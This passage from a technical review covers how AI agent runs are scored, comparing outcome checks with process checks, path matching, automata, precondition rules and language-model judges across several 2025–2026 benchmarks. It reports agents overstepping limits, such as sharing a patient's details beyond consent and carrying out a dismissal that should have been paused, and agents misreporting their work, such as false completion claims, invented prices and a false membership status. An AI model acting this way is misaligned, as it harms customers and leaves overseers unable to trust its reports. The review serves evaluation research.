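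The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it had labelled examples from the same domains and the judges had none. When Advani trained a program of this kind on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. The judges were also older models, including GPT-4o, and a current model might do better.

The gap is even wider on AppWorld, where the best judge has an AUROC of 0.54 and the program has 0.95, but this is not evidence that the judges performed poorly. The AppWorld test sets contain only failed runs, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would therefore give every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

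The program's 0.95 is less useful than it looks for the same reason. It shows that agents that claim success call the apps in different sequences from agents that admit failure, but the status field already records which agents claimed success. An operator needs to distinguish false claims of success from true ones, and only the τ²-bench results are relevant to that.

### Right result, broken procedure

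In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that had passed, which evaluators usually don't inspect further. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then acted as judge, with access to the written policy, the expected result and the full transcript.

The judge made four checks for consistency between the policy, the tool results, the agent's actions and its statements:

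| Check | What must agree | A failure from the airline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and what the agent does | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | Kimi described a 48-hour free cancellation period that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims and its tool calls | The customer agreed to a transfer and the agent never made the call |
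| Data faithfulness | The tool results and the figures the agent reports | Kimi gave a departure time of 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00 |

Cao and colleagues added two checks on the conversation, covering whether the agent followed the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They multiply all six by the benchmark's own result *U*, which is also 0 or 1:

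$$U' = U \times I_{pc} \times I_{pf} \times I_{ec} \times I_{df} \times I_{intent} \times I_{qf}$$

The first four *I* terms follow the order of the table, and the last two are the checks on wishes and questions. Failing any one check sets its term to 0, which makes the whole product 0.

In GPT-5's retail results, the benchmark passed 79 percent of runs, but only 58 percent of runs also passed all six checks. The 21 percent that passed the benchmark but failed at least one check were corrupt successes, and they made up 27 percent of the successes (0.21/0.79).

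| Agent and domain | Success | Success after the checks | Corrupt share of successes | All four attempts succeed | All four, after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
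| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The checks can change which model looks better. In retail, Mistral scores 0.68 and Kimi 0.61 on the benchmark's own measure, but after the checks Mistral scores 0.16 and Kimi 0.27.

The last two columns give Pass^4, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all four attempts. GPT-5's retail score falls from 0.58 to 0.24 when corrupt successes are counted as failures. A drop like this is expected, because a single corrupt attempt makes the whole task count as failed. If corrupt successes were spread randomly over GPT-5's successful attempts, the score would have fallen further, to about 0.17, so the violations probably cluster on certain tasks.

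### How a corrupt run passes

In one airline task, a customer complained about a delayed flight and claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which listed the membership as "regular", but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The benchmark passed the run because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged. The summary looked professional, but the false membership status could have led the colleague to give the customer compensation they weren't entitled to.

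In another run, a customer wanted to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of the customer's five reservations, stopped at one from Newark to Orlando, and transferred the case with a note that described that reservation as the Philadelphia trip. It never opened the right reservation. Despite this process error, the end state was right because the correct outcome was to cancel nothing.

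Both runs passed partly because the right end state was an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks in the same way.

Corrupt successes also occurred in runs where the agent had to change something. Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, and the customer agreed. When Mistral made the change, the system charged $209. The run still passed because the final booking matched the expected one.

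### How far to trust the corrupt-success figures

These figures rely on a language model as judge, and GPT-5 judged its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and confirmed 89 percent of them. They also read all 131 airline runs the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 94 to 95 percent, depending on the agent. Removing the false alarms would lower the airline shares by only two to four percentage points. They did not do the same for the successes the judge had cleared, so it is unclear how many violations it missed.

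For two types of error, unnecessary calls and harmful or disallowed actions, they also compared the agent's calls with the task's list of expected actions. The agent had made a call outside the list in about 90 percent of the cases the judge flagged. This is weaker support, because a reasonable call can be missing from the list.

Some of the faults lay in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel her ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused, found her a new flight and gave an accurate price. The program playing the customer agreed to book it but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The benchmark passed the run because the database was unchanged, and would have failed it if GPT-5 had completed this legitimate booking.

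Cao and colleagues conclude from such cases that some task definitions leave out legitimate alternatives, that the check of the whole database can contradict a task's written criteria, and that the simulated customer can end a conversation too soon. They also acknowledge that their formula treats all violations as equally serious, so an agent that misstates a baggage allowance receives the same penalty as one that charges three times the agreed price.

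### Wrong words and wrong actions

Many of the violations concern what the agent said. By the paper's counts, the 131 airline runs contained 178 violations, and 95 of them (53 percent) were false statements about the policy or the data. Only 50 (28 percent) were failures of the policy compliance check, which comes closest to testing whether the agent chose the wrong action, and some of those were improper offers that the agent never carried out.

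If policy compliance were the only check, roughly 11 percent of GPT-5's airline successes, 15 percent of Kimi's and 29 percent of Mistral's would count as corrupt. The headline range of 27 to 78 percent therefore does not measure how often agents choose the wrong tools or use them in the wrong order.

Other measurements on τ²-bench also depend on what the evaluator counts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a judge to look for policy breaches in executed calls, and it flagged 9.7 percent of all runs, successful or not. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used fixed rules to check only agents' changes to the airline database. By that standard, 95 to 99 percent of successful runs had no violations, although 17 of 98 from another model did.

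*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checked whether the agent had read the information the policy required before making a change. In GPT 5.4's successful runs, 25.4 percent of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6 percent in retail tasks lacked a required look-up. These changes may still all have been permissible, because an agent that guesses correctly can make a permitted change while breaking the rule that it look first.

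The missing look-ups are the closest match to runs B and C. A closing message is unlikely to reveal that they are missing, because the change it reports was made and was correct.

### Newer models and fixed rules

All three developers in Cao and colleagues' study have since released newer models, and the models Advani tested also have successors. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) provides more recent evidence from November 2026 tests of 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

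The agents worked as patient advocates, who help people obtain care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the advocate must find out which insurance plan pays for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 simulated cases from real ones. As the agent took each action, a program checked whether the agent had permission, whether it had evidence for the facts it used, and whether the case prohibited the action. No language model took part in the grading, although one translated the agent's requests into actions that the program could process.

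Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921, or 28 percent, they broke at least one rule. In 164 of the 254 the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or wrote something without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one kind of violation. The 28 percent is close to GPT-5's 27 percent on τ-bench, probably by coincidence, since the tasks and rules are so different.

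Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6 percent, but only 52.5 percent of its runs both completed the case and followed the rules. Grok 4.6 completed 66.0 percent and had the same 52.5 percent when rule-following was also required. Opus 5 broke a rule in 36 percent of the cases it completed, Kimi K3 in 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra in 14 percent. The problem therefore persists in newer models, at least on long tasks with strict rules about consent. However, there were only 47 cases, so the differences between the best models are not reliable.

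One patient allowed the agent to contact a primary care office about a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent, which didn't cover the clinic. Agents completed this case in 16 runs and broke the rules in all of them.

Vasudevan and colleagues found that, among completed cases, runs with a rule violation took 80 steps on average, while clean runs took 56. When the same model had both kinds of run on the same case, the run with the violation was usually longer. Violations were also more common on harder cases, rising from 11 percent of completed runs on the easiest group to 45 percent on the hardest. An evaluator who looked for suspiciously short runs would miss many violations.

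Reviewers found 717 closing reports that clearly claimed completion, but 233 of them (32 percent) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. These claims were true 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30 percent of the time for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so others settled the disputed reports.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow a long company handbook. Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, and agents often cited the sections they had violated. In one task, GPT-5.5 should have paused an employee's dismissal and referred it to someone with authority. In every trial examined, it instead revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure to colleagues.

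### Lucky passes in software repair

Coding benchmarks can also miss process errors, since they usually judge an agent by whether its fix passes a set of tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported by software users. The study compared each successful run with other successful runs on the same task and scored how sensibly the agent had explored the code, edited it and tested the result.

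Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 (10.7 percent) scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "lucky passes". They sorted these into five groups:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated similar attempts until one passed | 42 |
| Made a partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Made a short fix and never checked it | 19 |
| Used a valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Explored the code at great length without focus | 5 |

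Only some of these are corrupt successes. The 15 valid but unusual runs contain no obvious fault, and without them the share falls to 9.4 percent. Repeated attempts waste time and money but may not break any rule. The 41 partial fixes don't properly repair the software, and the tests are too weak to show it. A better outcome check would catch them without examining the process.

The 10.7 percent also depends on the cut-off, which Sahoo and colleagues took from a smaller set of runs, where it best separated passes from failures. The differences between models are harder to dismiss because the same cut-off applied to all of them. Lucky passes made up 0.5 percent of the successes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6, though newer than Opus 4.5, had a rate of 18.7 percent and was especially prone to short fixes that it never tested.

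## How can tool choice and order be scored when several paths are valid?

Of the 122 software repairs that Sahoo and colleagues called lucky passes, 15 had no obvious flaw except an unusual approach. Many evaluators distrust process metrics because of cases like these. A grader that compares an agent's tool calls with a gold path will sometimes penalize the agent for finding a better one.

### The case against grading the path

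Developers often want to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order. In its January 2026 guide to testing agents, Anthropic says it found such tests "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. The company advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

Mohammadi's results from a simulated refund desk support this. Eight fixed rules missed all 50 runs in which the agent used a wrong tool, looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that required the procedure's exact sequence. It caught all 50 and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but a script had produced those clean runs, and the ninth rule is practically a copy of that script. When a language model handled the refund cases, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47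 episodes that the other eight had passed.

The strict rule may have been right to flag some of those 27 episodes. In 25 of them the agent escalated the case more than once, in 17 it escalated without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice (some episodes had more than one of these). Mohammadi also tried a looser rule that required the same calls in the same order but allowed extra ones. It still flagged the 17 episodes without an eligibility check and cleared the other 10. So the strict rule was wrong in at least 10 cases, and perhaps in all 27.

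Anthropic's guide still includes some process checks. Its sample graders for a refund task require the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation, although the guide presents them as an illustration of what is possible. It also recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund, so an evaluator has to look at the steps.

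In the guide's best example of a creative agent, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a τ²-bench task and came up with a better solution for the customer than the designers had planned. The benchmark scored the run as a failure. Because τ²-bench compares end states, the example is a poor argument for grading only outcomes. It shows that a reference result can be too narrow, just as a reference path can.

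### Which departures matter

Evaluators can classify most departures from a gold path by asking whether a later step depends on the missing or altered step, and whether a rule requires that step.

| Departure | How to recognise it | Example with the misaligned beam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | No later step depends on the difference and no rule forbids it | Makes two independent look-ups in the opposite order |
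| Waste | An extra call that no later step uses and no rule requires | Also runs a traffic forecast |
| Missing evidence | A later step relies on something the agent never looked up | Recommends a beam change without seeing the coverage map |
| Broken precondition | A rule requires a step before an action, even if the agent would have learned nothing new from it | Applies the change without an engineer's approval |

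Missing evidence and broken preconditions often occur together, but the 17 episodes without an eligibility check show why they need separate tests. The written procedure told the agent to confirm eligibility before moving any money. In these episodes the agent escalated, which moves no money, so it arguably broke no precondition. It may also have had enough evidence, since an agent that has read the order date and the refund policy can work out that the refund window has closed. An evaluator would have to read the episodes to check whether the agent had read both.

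Repeated escalations look like waste. They may still be worth counting, because a human colleague has to open each one.

### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

ADK, Google's toolkit, can compare an agent's tool calls with an expected list in three ways. Exact matching, the default, allows no extra, missing or reordered calls. In-order matching requires every expected call in the expected order but permits other calls in between. Any-order matching requires the same calls and ignores their order. With all three, each exchange with the user scores either 1 or 0, and the final score is the average across exchanges.

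The four invented runs on the misaligned beam show what each mode can detect, but none takes a valid alternative path. In a fifth invented run, E, the agent retrieves the cell's performance figures and then does everything the agent did in run A. In a sixth, F, the agent makes the same calls as in run A but draws the coverage map for cell 21 instead of cell 12. The table counts a call as expected only if its arguments are also right.

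| Run | Tool calls | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Map → recommend → ticket | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recommend → map → ticket | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| C | Customer usage → recommend → ticket | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | None | Fail | Fail | Fail | undefined | 0 |
| E | Figures → map → recommend → ticket | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.75 | 1 |
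| F | Map of wrong cell → recommend → ticket | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Exact matching rejects run E, which many engineers would consider the best of the six runs. Any-order matching accepts run B, where the agent recommended a change before it had examined anything. In-order matching scores all six runs correctly, but only because each step in this gold path depends on the one before.

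In-order matching would do badly on a task with independent steps. ADK's documentation gives the example of an agent that issues five search queries whose order doesn't matter. Five queries have 120 possible orders, and in-order matching would accept just one. The documentation recommends exact matching when an agent must follow one specific path and any deviation counts as a failure. Exact matching also suits regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed how an agent handles established cases, because even a harmless variation is worth knowing about in those tests.

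### Precision and recall over tools

Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were expected, and recall is the share of expected calls that the agent made. Both give partial credit, so they separate run C from run D, both of which fail under all three matching modes. They also distinguish needless calls, which lower precision, from missing ones, which lower recall. Neither measures order, and run B gets full marks on both.

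Scoring tool selection with only one metric can mislead. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures tool selection by recall alone on a set of chemistry tasks. On tasks that needed two rounds of tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.74 rounds and solved 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.99 and solved 99 percent. Recall does not penalize Gemini's extra rounds, which are visible only because Liu and colleagues counted rounds separately.

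Bariah and colleagues' main path score for TelcoAgent-Bench is essentially recall with an order requirement and a deduction for extra calls, so it treats the order of every adjacent pair of steps as if it mattered.

### Graphs that fix only the order that matters

A dependency graph shows which steps need results from which other steps. An arrow from the coverage map to the recommendation means the map must come first. Two steps with no chain of arrows between them can run in either order or at the same time.

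Suppose an operator wants both the performance figures and the coverage map before any recommendation, and a ticket after it. Of the 24 possible orders for these four steps, the graph allows two, since either the figures or the map can come first. In-order matching would wrongly reject one of them.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses dependency graphs for 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Each reference step lists a tool, its arguments and the earlier steps it depends on. An agent that creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts has left out a required call, and one that cancels an order before checking eligibility has made its calls in the wrong order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares each run with the graph, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

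Classifying the errors showed that stronger models failed mainly by leaving out required calls (52 to 57 percent of their failures). Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or kept repeating an unsuitable call. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, which matters because these problems need different fixes.

However, a simple dependency graph can't represent a choice between valid paths. If an agent could establish the misalignment either from the coverage map or by auditing the neighbouring cells, a graph that requires the map is too strict, and one that requires neither is too loose. Naik and colleagues ran into this problem and left out scenarios with several equally valid paths, because these produced unstable reference traces and inconsistent scores. Excluding them makes the benchmark more reliable but removes the tasks that Anthropic is worried about.

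### Automata that list every valid path

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) represents the allowed choices as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which calls are allowed in each state and which state each call leads to. Any path from the starting state to a final state is valid.

For the misaligned beam, the states could be "nothing established", "misalignment seen", "change recommended" and "ticket created". Drawing the map of cell 12 moves the agent from the first state to the second. If auditing the neighbours would reveal the misalignment equally well, the designer adds it as a second path between those states.

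As the program follows a run through the automaton, it sorts each call into one of three types. A progress call moves to a new state. A self-loop, such as a permitted look-up that adds nothing, stays in the same state. Any call that the automaton doesn't allow in the current state counts as harmful, and the program records it without changing state. The program then removes the self-loops so that harmless look-ups don't affect most of the scores. A required look-up needs its own state, or the program would remove it too.

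Michelakis and colleagues calculate five metrics from the result. Path Correctness compares the cleaned-up run *a* with each loop-free valid path *g* and keeps the best match:

$$PC = \max_{g}\left[1 - \frac{2\,Lev(a, g)}{|a| + |g| + Lev(a, g)}\right]$$

Lev is again the Levenshtein distance, and the bars give the number of calls. A second metric, PC-KTC, averages Path Correctness with a measure of how many pairs of matching calls are in the right order (Kendall's tau, rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

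The Harmful-Call Rate is the share of the remaining calls that were harmful. Prefix Criticality also considers when they happened, on the grounds that an early mistake can spoil everything after it:

$$PrefixCrit = 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{N}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_k\,\beta^{k}$$

Here *N* is the number of remaining calls, and $m_k$ is 1 if call *k* was harmful and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, each position has half the weight of the one before. A score of 1 means no harmful calls. Finally, Efficiency divides the length of a valid path by the number of calls the agent made, including self-loops. If valid paths differ in length, it uses the longest one that is no longer than the run.

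The table shows how the four-state automaton scores the six runs when only the map of cell 12 counts as evidence and the other look-ups are permitted.

| Run | Path Correctness | PC-KTC | Prefix Criticality | Harmful-Call Rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C and F | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | undefined | 0 | undefined |
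| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Run E keeps full marks for correctness and loses marks only for efficiency, which seems fair. Runs C and F get the same scores because neither agent looked at cell 12.

The metrics disagree about whether run B is better than run C. Path Correctness ranks run B below run C because a swap counts as two edits and a missing map lookup counts as one. The same way of counting affects TelcoAgent-Bench's one-edit tolerance. The two measures of harmful calls rank run B above run C because the agent in run B did eventually look at the map.

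Run B's harmful-call rate also counts one mistake twice. The automaton ignores the premature recommendation, so there is still no valid recommendation to log when the agent creates the ticket, and that call counts as harmful too. Michelakis and colleagues describe a robot arm that makes three harmful calls because it skipped opening its gripper. To reduce the effect of local mistakes on Path Correctness, they also compare a run with repaired versions of itself, in which each harmful call is deleted or replaced with a permitted look-up. This raised the average for the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.65.

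An agent that does nothing scores surprisingly well. Run D has no harmful calls, and it gets 0.25 on PC-KTC because the order measure defaults to 0.5 when fewer than two calls match. Similarly, in the experiments, the smallest of the eight models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 0.72 harmful calls per run, about half as many as the best model, but it typically stopped after two calls.

The experiments covered simulated settings such as a farm rover, a robot arm and a legal compliance desk. At the compliance desk, every run passed a check of the end state, but Path Correctness averaged only 0.41. In one task, the agent had to check whether a policy was in the terms of service before enforcing it. It enforced the policy without checking, but the end state was still correct.

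Michelakis and colleagues verified an automaton by hand for every prompt, with about ten prompts per setting. That is a lot of work, and it doesn't fully answer the objection about rigid tests. If an agent finds a valid approach that nobody put into the automaton, its calls count as harmful rather than merely unhelpful.

### Rules about what must come first

Precondition rules avoid this by permitting everything they don't forbid. For the misaligned beam, one rule could forbid an agent from recommending a change to a cell until it has seen a coverage map of that cell. This rule flags runs B, C and F and passes A and E. It also passes approaches the designer never thought of, as long as the agent sees the map before recommending a change. If an audit of the neighbours is good enough evidence, the rule can accept either the map or the audit. Run D breaks no precondition rule because the agent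 takes no action, so the evaluator also needs a rule about what a finished run must contain.

Mohammadi's eight rules work this way. One bans refunds without a passing eligibility check, another bans refunding any amount other than the authorised one, and a third requires every run to contain a refund or an escalation. On the runs with injected faults, the rules caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop. They raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but they couldn't have, because the script that produced those runs follows every rule.

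These rules catch only the errors somebody thought to write down. The second look-up of the order broke none of them, and they missed every invented promise because they don't check the reply. But catching the second look-up didn't require an exact sequence. A rule that the agent must read the item's refund policy before refunding or escalating would have caught all 50 wrong-tool runs. It could have flagged at most 17 of the 47 episodes, because the other 30 passed the looser sequence rule, which already required the agent to read the policy.

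These rules can also run before a call takes effect. Naik and colleagues added checks for invalid arguments, skipped tools and irrelevant calls, and sent the agent an explanation when a check failed. The checks recovered 19.9 percent of failures and disrupted 0.5 percent of correct behaviour.

### Scoring the arguments

Calling the right tool with the wrong argument can do as much damage as calling the wrong tool. A metric that compares only tool names gives run F a perfect score.

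Michelakis and colleagues take a strict approach, treating a tool and its arguments as a single unit, so watering plant A differs from watering plant B as much as watering differs from harvesting. This is reasonable for cell numbers and order numbers but too harsh for a search query or the text of a ticket. Naik and colleagues built their simulated tools to match identifiers exactly and free text by meaning. Anthropic's sample graders use limits and patterns, such as a maximum refund or any file within a certain folder, which suit arguments with a range of acceptable values.

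An evaluator can also check where a value came from without knowing in advance what it should be. Mohammadi's program keeps a pool of known values for each run, starting with the email address and order number in the request. Every successful tool call adds the values it returned. If the agent passes an argument that isn't in the pool, the program flags it as invented.

This check catches made-up values but misses real values used in the wrong place. If an earlier look-up had listed cell 21 as a neighbour of cell 12, an agent that wrongly drew the map for cell 21 would pass. Catching that error requires a rule that links two calls, such as Mohammadi's rule that the owner of a refunded order must be the customer whose identity the agent verified.

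### Language models as judges of steps

Some process errors are hard to check with code. A traffic forecast, for example, may be a sensible precaution or a waste of time, depending on what the engineer wrote. A language model can judge such cases by reading the whole run.

In the simplest design, the evaluator writes the requirements as statements, and the judge answers yes or no to each. One example in ADK's documentation is that the agent calls a geocoding tool before a weather tool. This is a precondition rule in plain English, which is easier to write than code but less predictable.

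#### One judge or several

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides scoring among specialised judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. One judge assesses whether the agent selected the best tool for each subtask, and another assesses whether it called the tool with valid arguments and interpreted the output faithfully. Others assess the plan, whether the agent followed it, and the agent's logic and efficiency.

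The specialist judges were tested on 59 runs of a research agent in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 267 of the errors, or 95 percent. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 154, or 55 percent. The difference was greatest for minor errors, of which the specialist judges found 81 percent and the single judge found less than a third.

Six judges have six chances to flag an error, however, and the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms they raise between them. The results for individual judges give some idea:

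| Judge | Errors found | Flags that matched a marked error | Errors found and correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 97% | 65% | 64% |
| Tool calling | 97% | 88% | 41% |
| Plan adherence | 89% | 52% | 86% |

Some of the unmatched flags were real errors that the experts had missed, so the judges are probably more precise than the middle column suggests. The last column is more concerning for anyone who wants to fix the agent, because the tool-calling judge noticed nearly every error in its area but cited the right place for fewer than half.

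The figures also depend on who decides whether a judge has found an error. When Jia and colleagues replaced the human reviewers with another language model, the tool-calling judge's figure fell from 97 to 79 percent, although the judge's instructions hadn't changed.

#### Finding the first mistake

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the judges themselves. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as a search that finds nothing. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects itself. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89 percent of the steps.

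Of 20 models tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning did best. It labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8 percent of runs. The first mistake matters most for diagnosis because it may have caused the later ones.

Even 81.6 percent is only about 19 points above the score a judge would get by marking every step correct, which is roughly 63 percent based on the benchmark's published step counts. Most of the open models fell below that baseline, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, at 54 percent. Newer models may well do better, but they need to be compared with the same baseline.

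The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely were too generous, especially with neutral steps, which they usually marked as correct. In Mohammadi's test, the step judge was too strict. It flagged four of the 47 episodes that the rules had passed, although the agent had only repeated a call in each. It also found all 50 invented arguments in the injected faults but classified 35 of them as wrong tools. Language models can often detect that something is odd about a run, but evaluators should check their answers by hand to determine whether the problem is waste or missing evidence.

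The percentage of correct steps can also favour a weaker agent. Fan and colleagues collected runs from five agents, and the weakest, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a relatively high percentage of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

#### One call per run

Judges that examine every step separately can be too slow and expensive for a busy service. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that calls the judge once per run. A program first marks outputs that look like errors, then shortens long outputs and removes repetition until the record fits into 50,000 characters, cutting ordinary steps before suspicious ones. The judge then identifies the steps where the run probably went wrong and the likely cause, and scores the run on a fixed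 rubric.

On 73 failed runs, the new system cost $0.42 in total and took about half an hour. AgentRx, an existing method that makes several calls per run, cost $2.46 and took nearly four and a half hours. Both used GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the runs where each method reported a failure, the new system located it within three steps of the human annotators' mark 83 percent of the time on one set of tasks and 82 percent on the other, compared with 45 and 59 percent for AgentRx.

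In one of these runs, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent said this was possible, then cancelled the whole order. No tool returned an error, so a check for error messages would have found nothing wrong. AgentRx flagged an unrelated policy breach much earlier in the run. The single-call judge flagged the false assurance, the cancellation and the agent's failure to acknowledge the mistake.

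That example also reveals a flaw in the comparison. The judge listed three steps where the annotators had marked one, and the score doesn't penalise extra suggestions, so a judge that lists more steps has a better chance of being close. Every run in the test had failed, so the results don't show how often the system would find fault with a good one. An operator would need that figure before using the system on live traffic, where most runs may be fine.

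### What a low tool score can reveal

*EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about satellite data. The agents had tools for tasks such as fetching earlier images of a place or switching from ordinary images to radar. GPT-5.1 solved 63 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 64 percent. But on a tool-use measure called Tool-any, GPT-5.1 scored 0.368, the lowest of the 11 models, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.664. The next-lowest score was 0.512.

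An evaluator who saw only the answers would consider the two models interchangeable. The tool score suggests that GPT-5.1 may often have guessed, or at least answered without the evidence the task was meant to require. It did call tools, since runs without a tool call counted as failures and were rare for the GPT models.

The results by task type are ambiguous. GPT-5.1 scored lowest on visual understanding, as one would expect if it skipped useful tools. But it scored 50 percent on questions about change over time, higher than any other general-purpose model, and those questions are hard to answer without fetching older images. It may sometimes have found the evidence another way. Running the same questions without tools would show how many of its answers it could have guessed.

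### Choosing an instrument

A low score is a reason to read some of the runs. The best scoring method is usually the least strict one that still catches the errors that matter.

| Task | Instrument | What it will get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test of an established workflow | Exact matching | Flags every harmless variation |
| Several independent searches | Any-order matching, or precision and recall | Ignores order completely |
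| Some look-ups must come before an action, and the tools are not in dispute | Dependency graph | Rejects valid substitutes for a required tool |
| Few tools, a few known routes and actions that are hard to undo | Automaton | Treats unforeseen approaches as harmful |
| Many possible routes and a few firm rules | Precondition rules | Misses anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Whether a step was sensible depends on the context | Language model judge, tested on runs with known errors and on good runs | Confuses waste with error, and often misplaces the first mistake |

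Precondition rules suit most support and network tasks, with a language model judge for what the rules can't express. TelcoAgent-Bench could switch to this method without new dialogues. An engineer would go through the 20 gold paths and note, for each step, which later step uses its result and whether the operator's rules require the step. Steps that meet neither condition would become optional, and an agent that retrieved the performance figures before drawing the map would no longer count as leaving the path.

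## How should outcome and process scores be combined to judge reliability?

An evaluator who scores both an agent's process and its outcome has at least two scores for each run. Someone must then decide whether the run succeeded and whether the agent is ready for use. The evaluator can report the scores side by side, combine them in a weighted sum, or turn some of them into gates. A gate is a condition that a run must meet to count as a success, whatever its other scores.

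### Scores side by side

TelcoAgent-Bench, by Bariah and colleagues, reports summaries and paths in separate tables. This helps anyone trying to improve an agent, because an agent that calls too many tools needs a different fix from one that skips steps.

Separate outcome and process scores are less useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent than the share of runs that pass both checks. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's runs end in the right state and 80 percent follow the procedure. The share that does both is 80 percent if the same runs fail both checks, 60 percent if no run fails both, and otherwise in between. To find the actual share, the evaluator has to apply both checks to each run and count the runs that pass both.

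### What a weighted sum gives away

A weighted sum produces a single number, but a good score on one measure can offset a bad score on another. For Qwen-7B in English, averaging summary similarity with the Sequence Alignment Score (SAS) gives (0.848 + 0.289)/2 = 0.57. Summary similarity contributes three quarters of that score, even though none of the model's runs came within one edit of the gold path.

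Averaging the outcome and process scores barely changes how the eight models rank. Gemma-3-4B drops from third to fifth. But the summaries add between 0.41 and 0.44 to every model's total, so all the models look better than their paths alone would suggest, and one with a weak path could still reach a pass mark.

For single runs, the average can rank a faulty run above a sound one. Suppose the text score is word overlap (ROUGE-1). One agent follows run A's path, which is the gold path, and describes its work in the faithful rewording that scored 0.37, so its average is (0.37 + 1)/2 = 0.69. Another agent follows run B's path, recommending a change before looking at the coverage map, but writes the gold summary word for word, so its average is (1 + 0.667)/2 = 0.83.

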